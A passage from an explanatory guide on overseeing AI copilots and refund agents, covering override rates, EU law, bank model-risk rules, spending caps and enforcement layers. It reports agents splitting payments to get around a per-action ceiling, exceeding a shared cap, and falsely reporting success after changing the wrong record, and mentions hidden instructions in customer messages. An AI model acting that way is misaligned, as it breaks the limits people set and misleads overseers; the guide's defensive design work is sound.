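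The researchers then examined 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires made after the test arrived. They counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired, then divided each recruiter's total by the most exceptions that recruiter could have made. This exception rate averaged 22%. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Workers stayed about 6% less time for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate, even after the researchers allowed for differences in location and applicant pool.

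The researchers checked whether recruiters' exceptions brought in people who were better in some other way. They found no sign that exceptions raised hourly output among the quarter of workers for whom they could see it. They also compared applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired before them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, an estimate too noisy to rely on.

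This was not an experiment. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a green applicant who turned one down would look like one the recruiter ignored. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's own impressions may be worth more in skilled work. Still, the recruiters often seem to have overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

If a company forbade exceptions, it would turn the advice into a decision, and the recruiter would only carry it out. Any fact the test can't take into account would no longer count, however important. At the refund desk, for example, the fraud model may use the customer's history but not the photograph of the smashed lamp, so the photograph couldn't affect the refund.

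Overrides help or hurt depending on how often they are right. Suppose the copilot recommends whether to grant each of the 200 large refund requests and is wrong on 20. Two teams of clerks each handle a month of such requests and overrule the copilot 30 times.

| Invented month of 200 large requests | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 18 | 12 |
| Right recommendations overruled | 12 | 18 |
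| Wrong decisions at the end | 14 | 26 |
| Wrong decisions if nobody could overrule | 20 | 20 |

Teams A and B both override the copilot 15% of the time, but Team A's overrides improve results and Team B's make them worse. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, overriding improves results only when more than half of the overrides are correct.

Firms could also cap the number of exceptions, an intermediate policy that Hoffman and colleagues mention. A cap would reduce the damage Team B does, but once a clerk had used up her exceptions, the copilot would decide the rest of the month's cases. It seems better to let clerks overrule the copilot whenever they can cite a fact the system didn't have, such as a courier's report that the driver dropped the parcel. "She sounded honest on the phone" is a weaker reason, and the desk can check later whether such overrides turn out well.

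### When European law treats a score as a decision

In the European Union, the difference between advice and a decision also matters legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

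On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the score and the customer. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called the SCHUFA case after Germany's main credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes how a consumer whose credit application had failed because of a SCHUFA score wanted to know the logic behind it and have the data erased. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

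The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to a National Law Review article on the case, it is enough that the score in fact makes the person ineligible and the company refuses on that basis, even if the score doesn't trigger the refusal automatically. Otherwise the consumer would have a gap in protection, because the lender doesn't know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say it had made no decision. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. The Court sent the case back to the German court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring.

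The Court set no percentage for "strongly". The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the best evidence for or against a company may be its own records of how often staff override the system. If clerks grant only one labelled request in a thousand, the company will struggle to argue that the label is only advice. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner said on the day of the judgment that it was also relevant to other AI systems that prepare decisions. A retailer's refusal of a $40 refund probably doesn't affect a customer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but adding the customer to a fraud list that other shops use might.

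Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

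These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law known as the Omnibus had moved the start date for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products under existing EU safety law to 2 August 2028. Even then, the invented desk's fraud model would probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring. That exemption doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR.

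### How banks check predictive models

Banks have faced this problem longer than most companies because they have used credit scores for decades. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports a June 2024 speech in which Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, compared AI with electronic trading. He said both began as an input to human decisions, then became a co-pilot and finally an agent, with the risks of weak controls rising steeply at each stage. He wanted banks to have controls in place before they moved to the next stage. But a score cut-off can become a rule without anyone deciding to make that move, so banks also check how people use a model after its approval.

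American banks used to work under *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They don't enforce the guidance itself, but they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

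The new guidance keeps the main parts of the old method. Before first using a model, a bank normally validates it. The bank first checks whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose, then compares its output with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. If a fraud model gives a thousand requests a score of about 0.03, roughly 30 should turn out to be fraudulent, and if 90 do, the score is misleading. After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model, since customers, products and markets change. Experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made should challenge the work throughout.

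The regulators also treat the use of a model as part of its risk. A sound model with accurate output can still be high-risk if people misuse it, and a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and review its controls. For example, a bank might start using a fraud score to decide refusals when it was built to help clerks choose which cases to read first.

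The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to set suitable controls for them through their existing risk management. It therefore covers a bank's fraud model but not the copilot that turns the fraud score into a recommendation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use generative AI and agents.

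The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it issued a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The framework refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government now uses. It creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that state bank supervisors published their own framework in September.

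In the OCC's examples, AI that advises is only one risk tier below AI that decides. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions are in the highest of four tiers, and AI-assisted underwriting, where a person should still decide, is in the next. The OCC also suggests that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it becomes relevant to decisions, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Nor does the OCC assume that human review is effective. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject an action. A high volume of approvals may undermine the reviewer's oversight.

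A copilot needs more frequent checks than a credit-scoring model does. Its output can vary from one run to the next, and the vendor may change the underlying model, so, as Steptoe notes, validating it once may not be enough. A company can keep a few hundred closed cases with known answers and run the copilot on them after every update.

### Working measures for the refund desk

Disagreeing with a system should take no more clicks, signatures or explanations than agreeing with it. If the retailer requires a written reason for granting a labelled request, it should also require one for refusing it. Cases where a clerk overrules the copilot take longer, so they should count for more towards her quota.

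For decisions with serious consequences, the clerk should judge the case before she sees the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. On the 200 large requests, she would enter "grant" or "refuse" before the copilot's recommendation appears. The copilot would save her no time on the decision, but it would still write the letter. The large requests take less than 17 hours a month, so the retailer can spare the time. Doing the same for thousands of small requests would remove most of the reason for having a copilot, so a random sample of those is enough.

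Judging first also lets the desk record the clerk's first judgement, the copilot's advice and her final decision. The final decision alone can't show whether she agreed with the copilot or gave in to it. The full record can reveal automation bias, where she often drops a right judgement for wrong advice, and algorithm aversion, where she often keeps a wrong judgement despite right advice.

The screen should show how uncertain a score is in terms a clerk can use. Instead of "high risk", which sounds like a finding, it could say "About 29 in 100 requests with this label turned out to be fraudulent", using the invented figures above. That gives her a reason to look at the evidence. The numbers should come from past outcomes, because a language model's statement that it is 95% sure may have little to do with how often it is right.

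When a clerk overrules a score or a recommendation, she should record why, preferably by picking the deciding fact from a short list and adding a line of her own. Someone then has to read these reasons. If clerks keep overruling the copilot because the courier's report contradicts it, the company should give the copilot those reports.

The desk also needs to know which decisions were right. Ordinary business records won't show this, because many wrong refusals are never discovered. The retailer can have a second clerk decide a random sample of closed cases without seeing the advice or the first decision. Where the two clerks differ, a supervisor looks into the facts.

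With those results, a company can interpret the acceptance rate (the share of advice that clerks follow) and the override rate. The right acceptance rate depends on how good the advice is. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and clerks overrule only 1% of all recommendations, they accept at least nine in ten of the wrong ones. If only 1% are wrong, the same override rate may be appropriate.

| Reading | Possible trouble |
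|---|---|
| Clerks overrule far less advice than the sample shows to be wrong | They aren't checking it, or can't |
| Fewer than half of the overrides are right | They are rejecting good advice, or don't understand it |
| Overrides fall in busy weeks, though the advice is no better | The quota leaves no time to disagree |
| One clerk overrules far more often than colleagues with similar cases | She is biased, or knows something that they don't |
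| Overrides jump after an update | The advice has become worse, or one embarrassing mistake has cost it the clerks' trust |
| Nearly every case above a cut-off ends the same way | The cut-off has become a rule |

Each of these is a reason to look at cases before changing anything. The clerk who overrules the copilot most often may be the best one, and a manager who tells her to follow it more would lose the benefit of her knowledge. Monthly figures are also noisy. Team A was right in 18 of its 30 overrides, or 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. The retailer would need at least a quarter's figures to tell whether Team A is doing better than guessing.

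## Setting an agent's limits on actions, amounts and rates

A clerk can overrule a copilot because she sees its advice before anything happens. When an agent acts alone, nobody reviews the case first, so the company has to decide in advance what the agent may do. At the hypothetical refund desk, the rule "the agent pays up to $100" doesn't specify, for example, whose card the money may go to, how many refunds the agent may issue in a day, or whether it may hand the job to another agent.

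A company can set eight kinds of limit: the actions the agent may take, the data it may read, the accounts and counterparties it may deal with, the amount per action, the total per period, the rate of actions, the hours of operation, and the date the permission expires. It makes sense to set them in that order because the early limits can make later ones looser or unnecessary. An agent that can't edit bank details needs no limit on how many it edits in an hour. A refund that can go only to the card that paid for the goods is less useful to a thief, so the company can set a higher limit on the amount.

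### Permitted actions, data and recipients

The first three limits apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) proposes a set of permissions for each agent, listing the services it may call, the range of values it may enter and how often it may make calls. The framework allows an action only if the set contains everything the action requires, whereas a blanket permission, like the one PocketOS's chief executive described, allows any action. Listing what is allowed also blocks harmful actions that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden actions would miss.

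An agent's tools should be narrow. A general payment function lets the agent send any amount to any account. If the agent instead has a refund function that accepts only an order number and an amount, and looks up the card used for that order, it can't use the function to pay a stranger's account.

The refund agent needs to read the order, messages and earlier claims of the customer whose case is open. If it can't read other customers' orders, it can't leak them in a reply. The messages and attachments it reads can also contain hidden instructions. Sample policy code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore checks whether an instruction came from the person the agent works for or from its standing instructions, rather than from a retrieved document. This check is probably hard to apply to refunds, because the customer's message is both the request and untrusted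 text.

A limit on recipients can block payments to the wrong person that a limit on amounts would allow. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, includes a deliberately loose policy that lets an agent pay up to $50,000 to anyone, so a transfer to a thief within that limit breaks no rule. A stricter policy allows up to $2,500 to three named recipients. The retailer can't list thousands of customers, but allowing payments only to the card used for the order has the same effect.

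### An identity of its own

An agent needs its own account because the payment system applies limits to each account. If the agent uses a clerk's login, it gets all her permissions, including any left over from her previous job in the company. Each one's refunds also count towards the other's daily cap. The company can't suspend the agent without locking the clerk out, and the log records the agent's refunds under her name, even though she never saw them.

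An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends restricting an agent's access by task, resource and time period as well as by role. It also recommends giving each agent a named owner who can restrict or suspend it, and keeping logs that show which agent acted, who or what started the task, and what changed.

Most of this is ordinary administration within one company, but it is harder between companies because a supplier may have no reliable way to check whose agent is calling. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that controls depend on.

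### Ceilings and caps on amounts

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a case in which a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent its entire holding of another token, which its operator valued at about $450,000, apparently in error. A $1,000 limit on single payments would have stopped the transfer, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

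Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, give a formal version of such a ceiling. They propose that a customer-facing agent *s* may carry out an action *a* alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ(s)

Here v(a) is the size of the action's consequence, usually in money, and κ(s) is the agent's per-action ceiling. Any action above the ceiling goes to a person for approval. For actions with no monetary value, such as suspending an account, the company scores severity on its own scale.

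The ceiling stays the same however confident the agent is. Some controls stop an agent when signals inside the model suggest that it is unsure, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong. For example, it may confidently misread a complaint about a lamp as a request for a refund. The ceiling limits how much money is lost, even if the mistake goes undetected.

The limit on a single payment should not rise because the agent has plenty of its budget left. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) keeps the boundary between small and large payments fixed for this reason. A $900 refund is too large for the refund agent to issue alone, even at nine in the morning when it may have spent nothing.

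An agent can also cost a company money without making a transaction. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A Canadian tribunal awarded him $812.02. Aldridge and Krawciw conclude that v(a) should include what a customer can be expected to do in reliance on an agent's statement. By that rule, a message promising a $300 refund counts as $300 even if the agent has no access to the payment system.

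Many small actions can add up to a large loss, so Aldridge and Krawciw add an aggregate cap:

Σ v(a) ≤ K(s), summed over all the agent's actions in the window from t − Δ to t

If the total for the last Δ hours would exceed K(s), the agent stops acting alone until someone has reviewed the case. The window is a rolling one because, for an agent that works at night, a cap that resets at midnight would let a fault at 11:55 p.m. use up the rest of one day's allowance and then all of the next day's.

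The third limit is a joint cap on agents that share a model or the software that carries out their actions. Suppose the retailer also has an agent that issues vouchers and another that compensates customers for late deliveries, and the daily caps of the three are $15,000, $5,000 and $4,000. If the vendor updates the model and it starts to misread delivery dates, all three may overpay on the same day and pay out up to $24,000 in total. If they normally pay out about $16,000 a day together, a joint cap of $20,000 would reduce the worst case and still leave some room. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend only monitoring the joint total and give no formula for it, so a fixed joint cap goes slightly further than their proposal.

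They also want someone outside the agent's development team to review the ceilings. A company should treat an agent's authority as unlimited until it has documented a ceiling for that agent.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose these limits but don't test them. Their two simulations, both on synthetic data, cover changes in a model's behaviour and losses that hit several firms at once. Chen tested a related design in which each risky action uses up part of a fixed budget. Chen reports that low budgets prevented losses when three models proposed changes to a live database. This is some evidence for budgets in general, but the test didn't involve refunds, and a tight budget prevents losses partly by blocking a lot of work.

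### Splitting one payment into many

The easiest way around a per-action ceiling is to split a large payment. An agent with a $100 ceiling can still refund $900 by issuing nine refunds of $100. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, points out that limits on single transactions don't cap total spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed what the user intended.

An aggregate cap on the agent doesn't catch this either, because $900 is only 6% of $15,000. The desk's running total for each order catches it, and a total for each customer would also catch claims spread over several orders. The same formula works if the sum includes only payments to one recipient. The daily cap then limits the loss from a fault that affects many customers, while the customer's cap limits how much one person can collect through repeated claims.

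An agent that fails to issue a $300 refund may well split it into three of $100 because that completes the task, even when the customer is honest. Chen found that the three models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), the best available test of a shared cap, simulated a customer service department. One customer opened five tickets over twelve simulated days, and a different agent handled each. An agent could pay up to $20 without asking the finance agent. The employee handbook limited each customer to $40 a quarter, but the agents had to search for that rule and no software enforced it. In 47 of 60 runs across ten models, the agents together exceeded the $40 cap, even though each payment was within the $20 limit.

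Not knowing about the earlier payments doesn't fully explain this. In one run, the customer had already received $40. The billing agent looked up that total and paid another $10. The next agent saw the new total of $50 and paid another $15.

The test made the cap hard to keep, so the 78% failure rate doesn't predict how often agents would fail in real companies. The simulated customer hid earlier payouts, checking the payment history used up much of the time allowed for a ticket, and larger payments raised the agents' satisfaction scores. Real service desks often have similar pressures. After the workflow's controls were repaired, none of 20 new runs broke the cap, but those runs used only one model. These results are good evidence that a company can't rely on agents to keep a cap that exists only in a handbook, so software outside the model has to enforce it.

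The software that enforces a daily cap has to count correctly when requests arrive together. Suppose $150 of the day's cap is left and the agent starts two $100 refunds in the same second. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, avoids this by reserving the money in the same step as the check, so only $50 is left when the second request is checked.

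### Rate, hours and expiry

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent may take in an hour or a minute, whatever their size. It catches a fault that sends thousands of $1 refunds, whose total would take a long time to reach a cap on money. *ActWithin* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit for software that may replace some payments in a planned batch. The cap on amounts has to be high enough for one large legitimate replacement, and in its worked example such a cap allows three wrong replacements of 4 units each. A cap of one replacement allows only one of them.

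Limits on an agent's hours are useful when they match the hours of the people who could intervene. At the refund desk, the supervisor reviews refunds at five o'clock, an hour before the payments go to the bank. If the agent may issue refunds only from eight to five, the supervisor reviews every refund in time to cancel it, but customers who write in the evening have to wait until morning.

An agent's permission should also expire. The sample code in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires credentials that last no more than 900 seconds, so a stolen one is useless after 15 minutes. The agent's software can renew these credentials automatically, but the underlying permission needs a later end date, after which a person has to decide whether to renew it.

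Temporary permissions especially need an end date. *AESP* approves an action if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so the loosest policy sets the limit. If the retailer adds a $500 policy for a product recall and forgets to remove it, the agent's limit stays at $500 after the recall ends.

Some commercial products already offer several of these limits. *I-HITL* (2026) describes the wallets for agents sold by Circle, the company behind the digital currency USDC. According to Circle's documentation, users can cap how much an agent moves per transaction, day, week or month, and list the addresses it may or may not pay. Users set the amounts themselves, so the documentation can help a company decide which kinds of limit to use, but not what the amounts should be.

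### When one agent delegates to another

Delegation can undo all of these limits if the second agent has more authority than the first. Suppose the retailer's chat agent may refund up to $20 and its refund agent up to $100. A customer asks the chat agent for $60, and the chat agent passes the request to the refund agent. If the refund agent applies only its own limit, the chat agent's limit is in effect $100.

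*Bounded Agents* (2026) prevents this by giving the second agent only the permissions that both its own role and the first agent have. The $60 request would then fail, because the chat agent couldn't have granted it. If the task needs more authority, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires a new grant from an independent authority, such as a clerk at the refund desk.

The same rule applies to data. Ma and colleagues gave an assistant access to a public staff directory and let it pass questions to a specialist agent that could read full records in human resources, finance or security. In 70 of 90 runs, an employee received information they had no right to see. The specialist agent could have asked what the employee was allowed to see, but never did. When the request included the employee's permissions, nothing leaked in 20 runs and the employee still got an answer each time. Again,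 the researchers tested the fix on only one model.

Spending must also count towards one cap. Suppose the refund agent has $5,000 left for the day and hands part of its work to two helper agents. If each helper gets a copy of the $5,000 limit, the three agents can spend $15,000. Under the rules in *The Agent Operating System*, a helper may not have a larger budget or a later expiry than the agent that created it, and the helpers' combined budgets must fit within what that agent has left. The refund agent could give them $2,000 each and keep $1,000.

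*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) extends the rule to the money's purpose and recipient, so a refund budget can't become a voucher budget when one agent passes it to another. *Bounded Agents* also caps how many times agents may pass on a task. It has the surrounding software keep the count, because an agent shouldn't keep the record used to limit it.

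### The refund desk's exposure

The table sets out a full set of limits for the refund agent. All the figures are invented.

| Limit | Setting for the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Actions | Find orders, label cases, issue refunds, send confirmations |
| Data | Orders, messages and claims of the customer whose case is open |
| Recipient | Only the card that paid for the order |
| Amount per action | $100 |
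| Total per period | $100 per order; $15,000 in any 24 hours; $360,000 in any 30 days |
| Rate | 60 refunds an hour |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| Expiry | Credentials after 15 minutes; authority after 90 days |

The retailer bases the daily cap on expected spending. If the desk grants nearly all of the 8,000 small requests, at a mean of $40, it pays $320,000 a month, or about $10,667 a day. A cap of $15,000 leaves $4,333 for busier days. This is ample for chance variation, which will seldom move the daily total by more than about $1,500 if the requests are independent and their amounts typically differ from the mean by about $25. Real requests cluster after sales and holidays, so the retailer should also look at its busiest ordinary days from the past year.

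If a fault made the agent issue twenty $100 refunds a minute to different customers, it would pay out $60,000 in 30 minutes without the daily cap. The cap would stop it after 150 refunds, or 7.5 minutes, if the desk had paid nothing yet that day. If the desk had already paid its usual $10,667, the cap would stop the agent after 43 refunds, in a little over two minutes.

| Limits in force (invented) | Loss after 30 minutes | Loss after nine hours |
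|---|---|---|
| $100 per action | $60,000 | $1,080,000 |
| The same, with $15,000 a day | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| The same, with 60 refunds an hour | $6,000 | $15,000 |

The rate limit gives people time to react, though it doesn't reduce the largest possible loss for the day. The agent issues its first 60 refunds in three minutes and then has to wait until the next hour begins, so it takes just over two hours to reach the daily cap. A supervisor who notices and stops the agent within the first hour can keep the loss to $6,000.

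The daily cap does little to limit slow losses. Someone who takes the unused $4,333 every day can collect about $130,000 in 30 days without exceeding the cap. The monthly cap of $360,000 reduces that to $40,000, because genuine refunds already use $320,000. A company can set the monthly cap proportionally closer to expected spending because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. Neither cap detects an agent that wrongly grants 3% of ordinary requests, since that $9,600 a month is already part of the expected total. To find those errors, the company has to check a sample of cases.

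A cap that is too low also causes problems. If the retailer sets it at $9,000 a day, the agent will leave about $1,667 of ordinary refunds, or 42 requests, for clerks on an average day. At five minutes each, these take about three and a half hours a day, or 104 hours a month, which is more than half of one clerk's working time. Customers whose requests come up last in the day always have to wait. And because the agent reaches the cap nearly every day, reaching it is no longer a sign that something is wrong. A supervisor who raises the cap every afternoon to clear the queue will probably also raise it on the day of the fault.

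Even the $15,000 cap is too low in some weeks. If requests double after Christmas, expected refunds rise to $21,333 a day, and the cap sends about 158 requests a day to clerks, adding 13 hours of work. The retailer can avoid this by approving a higher cap in advance for those weeks, with an end date in January.

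## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The limits in the refund agent's table need software that refuses the actions they rule out. The quickest way to apply them is to write them into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with every case, and the agent will usually comply. But if the model outputs a $900 refund anyway, the program around it will issue the refund because it doesn't check the amount.

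### Why an instruction is not a limit

A language model generates each step from all the text it is given. The rule "never refund more than $100" is one sentence in that text, along with the customer's message, the order and the returns policy. It makes a $900 refund much less likely but still possible, because the model may instead follow a conflicting instruction, such as one to settle complaints quickly, or something the customer wrote.

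Suppose the agent follows the rule 999 times in 1,000. The invented desk receives 2,000 requests a month for more than $100, so the agent would break the rule about twice a month, which the retailer could probably tolerate. But the failures may not be random. If one customer finds wording that produces a $900 refund, others can copy it, and the prompt can't cap how many of them the agent pays.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, simulated service agents exceeded a written spending cap in most runs. Better models may break such rules less often, but a written rule still works only if the model follows it.

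Stating an agent's limits in its prompt is still worthwhile, because the agent will attempt fewer forbidden actions and clerks will have fewer refusals to sort out. But when the company estimates its possible losses, it should assume that the agent will not follow the prompt.

### Where a company can enforce a limit

A company can enforce a limit in the agent's list of tools, in a checking layer between the model and the tools, in the agent's credential, or in the application that holds the official data (the system of record).

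The model receives a list of the tools it can call. If the program refuses all other calls, the agent can't edit a customer's address or close an account unless a listed tool allows it. But the list doesn't control how the agent uses those tools, and a single general tool can let it get around the list's limits. For example, an agent with a command line can run any command a programmer could type, so it can contact any service for which it finds a password.

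A checking layer examines each proposed call before it runs. It has the amount, the order number and the time, and it can keep running totals. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, summarise the work of such a layer in a short formula:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, which specifies the actor, the action, what it affects and the context. Π is the company's set of policies. The result is a decision, d, and a set of obligations, Γ, such as logging the action or getting someone's approval. At the refund desk, a $60 refund might produce "allow" with an obligation to log it, and a $300 refund might produce "hold" with an obligation to ask a clerk. The layer applies fixed rules, so the model's reasoning can't create an exception. Raghav and colleagues work for SuperAgentX, a vendor in this field, but a company can write such a layer itself.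 The layer's main weakness is that it checks only the calls that pass through it.

A credential is the password, key or token that a service requires before it carries out a request. A limit on the credential applies however the agent reaches the service. If the customer database accepts the agent's credential for reading only, the agent can't edit a record even from a command line. But many services offer only broad credentials. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone who has the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because the string can't be limited to certain tables or to reading.

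A credential also works for anyone who steals it. In October 2026, the hosting company Railway disclosed that an outsider may have read the settings where its customers store passwords and keys, according to Datta, who writes for Prisma. Railway cancelled the API and project tokens issued before the incident.

The system of record can apply a limit to everyone. If a payment system rejects refunds above the price of the order, it does so whether the request comes from an agent, a clerk or a thief with a stolen credential. It also holds the latest balances, so it can keep totals correct when several agents act at once. But many payment products have few such settings, and a refund to the wrong customer will go through if it is otherwise valid.

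| Place | What it can stop | What gets past it | Refund limits that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Calls to functions that the agent doesn't need | Misuse of a listed tool; any other route to the same service | Permitted actions |
| Checking layer | Calls with a forbidden amount, recipient or time | Calls that don't go through the layer | Amount per action, rate, hours, totals across several tools |
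| Credential | Kinds of access that the agent lacks, by any route | Wrong amounts, in most cases; use by a thief | Data, permitted actions, expiry |
| System of record | Transactions that break its rules, whoever sends them | Valid transactions that nobody wanted | Recipient, amount, totals per order and per day |

A limit usually belongs in the system of record if that system supports it, because the agent can't make a payment without going through the payment system. The checking layer can enforce most other limits, but only if the agent doesn't hold the payment credential. An agent with the credential could contact the payment system directly, so the layer should keep the credential and attach it to the calls it has allowed.

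### One request through the Bounded Autonomy Layer

*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (Sohail and Haider, 2026) describes a checking layer, the Bounded Autonomy Layer (BAL), for a business application that companies use to manage clients, invoices and tasks. In one test, a user whose workspace contains three clients called John enters the request "Update John's phone number".

Before any request arrives, developers write a typed action contract for each action. The contract specifies the fields the model may fill in, the data type of each field, the permission the user needs, the rules for valid data and the application function that performs the action. For example, the contract for updating a client requires either the client's ID or a search term. An operator then publishes the list of actions, and the model can choose only from that list.

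BAL then filters the list by the user's permissions. If a permission check crashes, BAL leaves that action out. In one trial, a user with restricted rights had access to three of the six actions. When she asked to add a new client, which wasn't one of the three, the model replied that it didn't have that capability, and no request reached the application's server.

The user in the John example is allowed to update clients, so the model proposes an update with "John" as the search term and the new phone number. BAL checks her permission again, in case it has changed, and checks that all required fields are present. It then applies the same data rules as the application's ordinary forms. If a field is missing, BAL returns the field's name to the model. In another trial, a user asked for a new client called Acme, and the error message listed the missing email address and phone number. The model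 asked the user for both and finished the task in one round.

The search for "John" finds John Smith, John Doe and John Williams. BAL changes nothing and returns all three names so that the user can pick one.

Once she has picked one, the update can go ahead. If developers have marked this kind of workflow as sensitive, though, the screen first lists the planned actions, and she can approve them, remove one or cancel them all. Her approval is valid only in the chat where the model proposed the actions.

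BAL has no access to the database, so the application then makes the change itself, using the same function as the ordinary form. That function takes the workspace from the page the user has open, so the model can't switch to another one. The server checks the user's rights again, and the database code restricts the change to their workspace.

The retailer would have to adapt this design because the customers who write to its refund desk have no permissions in the payment system. BAL's filter would have to use the refund agent's own permissions, and a clerk would have to do the confirming.

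### What the test found

Sohail and Haider gave the system 25 tasks, once with all of BAL's checks on and once with the permission filter, validation and confirmation off. The tasks covered forbidden actions, incomplete requests, ambiguous names, multi-step workflows, records in another workspace, ordinary requests, and actions not yet published. With all the checks on, the system completed 23 tasks, took no unsafe action, and ended the other two tasks without changing any data. With those three off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice.

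The application's own checks stayed on throughout, so the results also give some idea of which layer stopped what.

| Where a proposed action stopped | BAL's checks on | BAL's checks off |
|---|---|---|
| BAL's permission filter | 3 | 0 |
| BAL's validation | 2 | 0 |
| BAL's confirmation step (held for the user) | 6 | 0 |
| The application's workspace restriction | 2 | 3 |
| The application's own permission check | 0 | 3 |
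| The application's business rules | 0 | 2 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 2 |

BAL's permission filter made no difference to safety in this test. With the filter off, the model proposed three forbidden actions, and the application's server refused all three. A company whose software already checks permissions properly would mostly gain clearer refusals from such a filter. The filter matters more for a company whose old software has weak checks.

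With the checks on, the system completed six more tasks: three with ambiguous names, two with several steps and one ordinary request. The paper's text reports no difference on ordinary requests, but its table gives a success rate of 83% for them with the checks off, and only that figure is consistent with the total of 17.

The agent with more restrictions finished more work, partly because BAL's error messages identified what was wrong. Without validation, the request for the Acme client failed with a general error, and the model tried guessed values until the third attempt succeeded. Sohail and Haider count that task as completed, although a client record with a guessed email address may be worse than no record. In multi-step tasks, when nobody had to confirm each step, the model sent all the steps in quick succession, and every one of these tasks failed. A program that waits for the result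 of each step might have prevented these failures without a person's approval.

The retailer's checking layer should therefore give reasons for its refusals, but word them carefully. An agent that receives "the limit is $100" may split the payment to stay under it. A message such as "a clerk will decide this refund" gives the agent a next step.

### Two changes to the wrong record

One of the two unsafe actions was adding a note to the wrong client's record. The other appears to be the model's response to the request about John. With the checks off, the model picked one of the three Johns, changed his record and reported success. The user then noticed that the data was wrong.

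Both changes passed every permission check because the user was allowed to edit clients, the client was in her workspace and the data had the right format. A permission covers a whole class of actions, such as editing any client in the workspace, but the user wanted only one of them. The application has no record of which John she meant, so its permission check can't verify that the model chose the right one.

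The same could happen at the refund desk if two customers called Maria Lopez had each bought a lamp and the agent refunded the wrong one. The refund would be within every limit, because the agent may issue refunds, $40 is below its ceiling, and the money would go to a card that paid for a lamp. The ceiling and the caps keep such a mistake small, but they can't prevent it.

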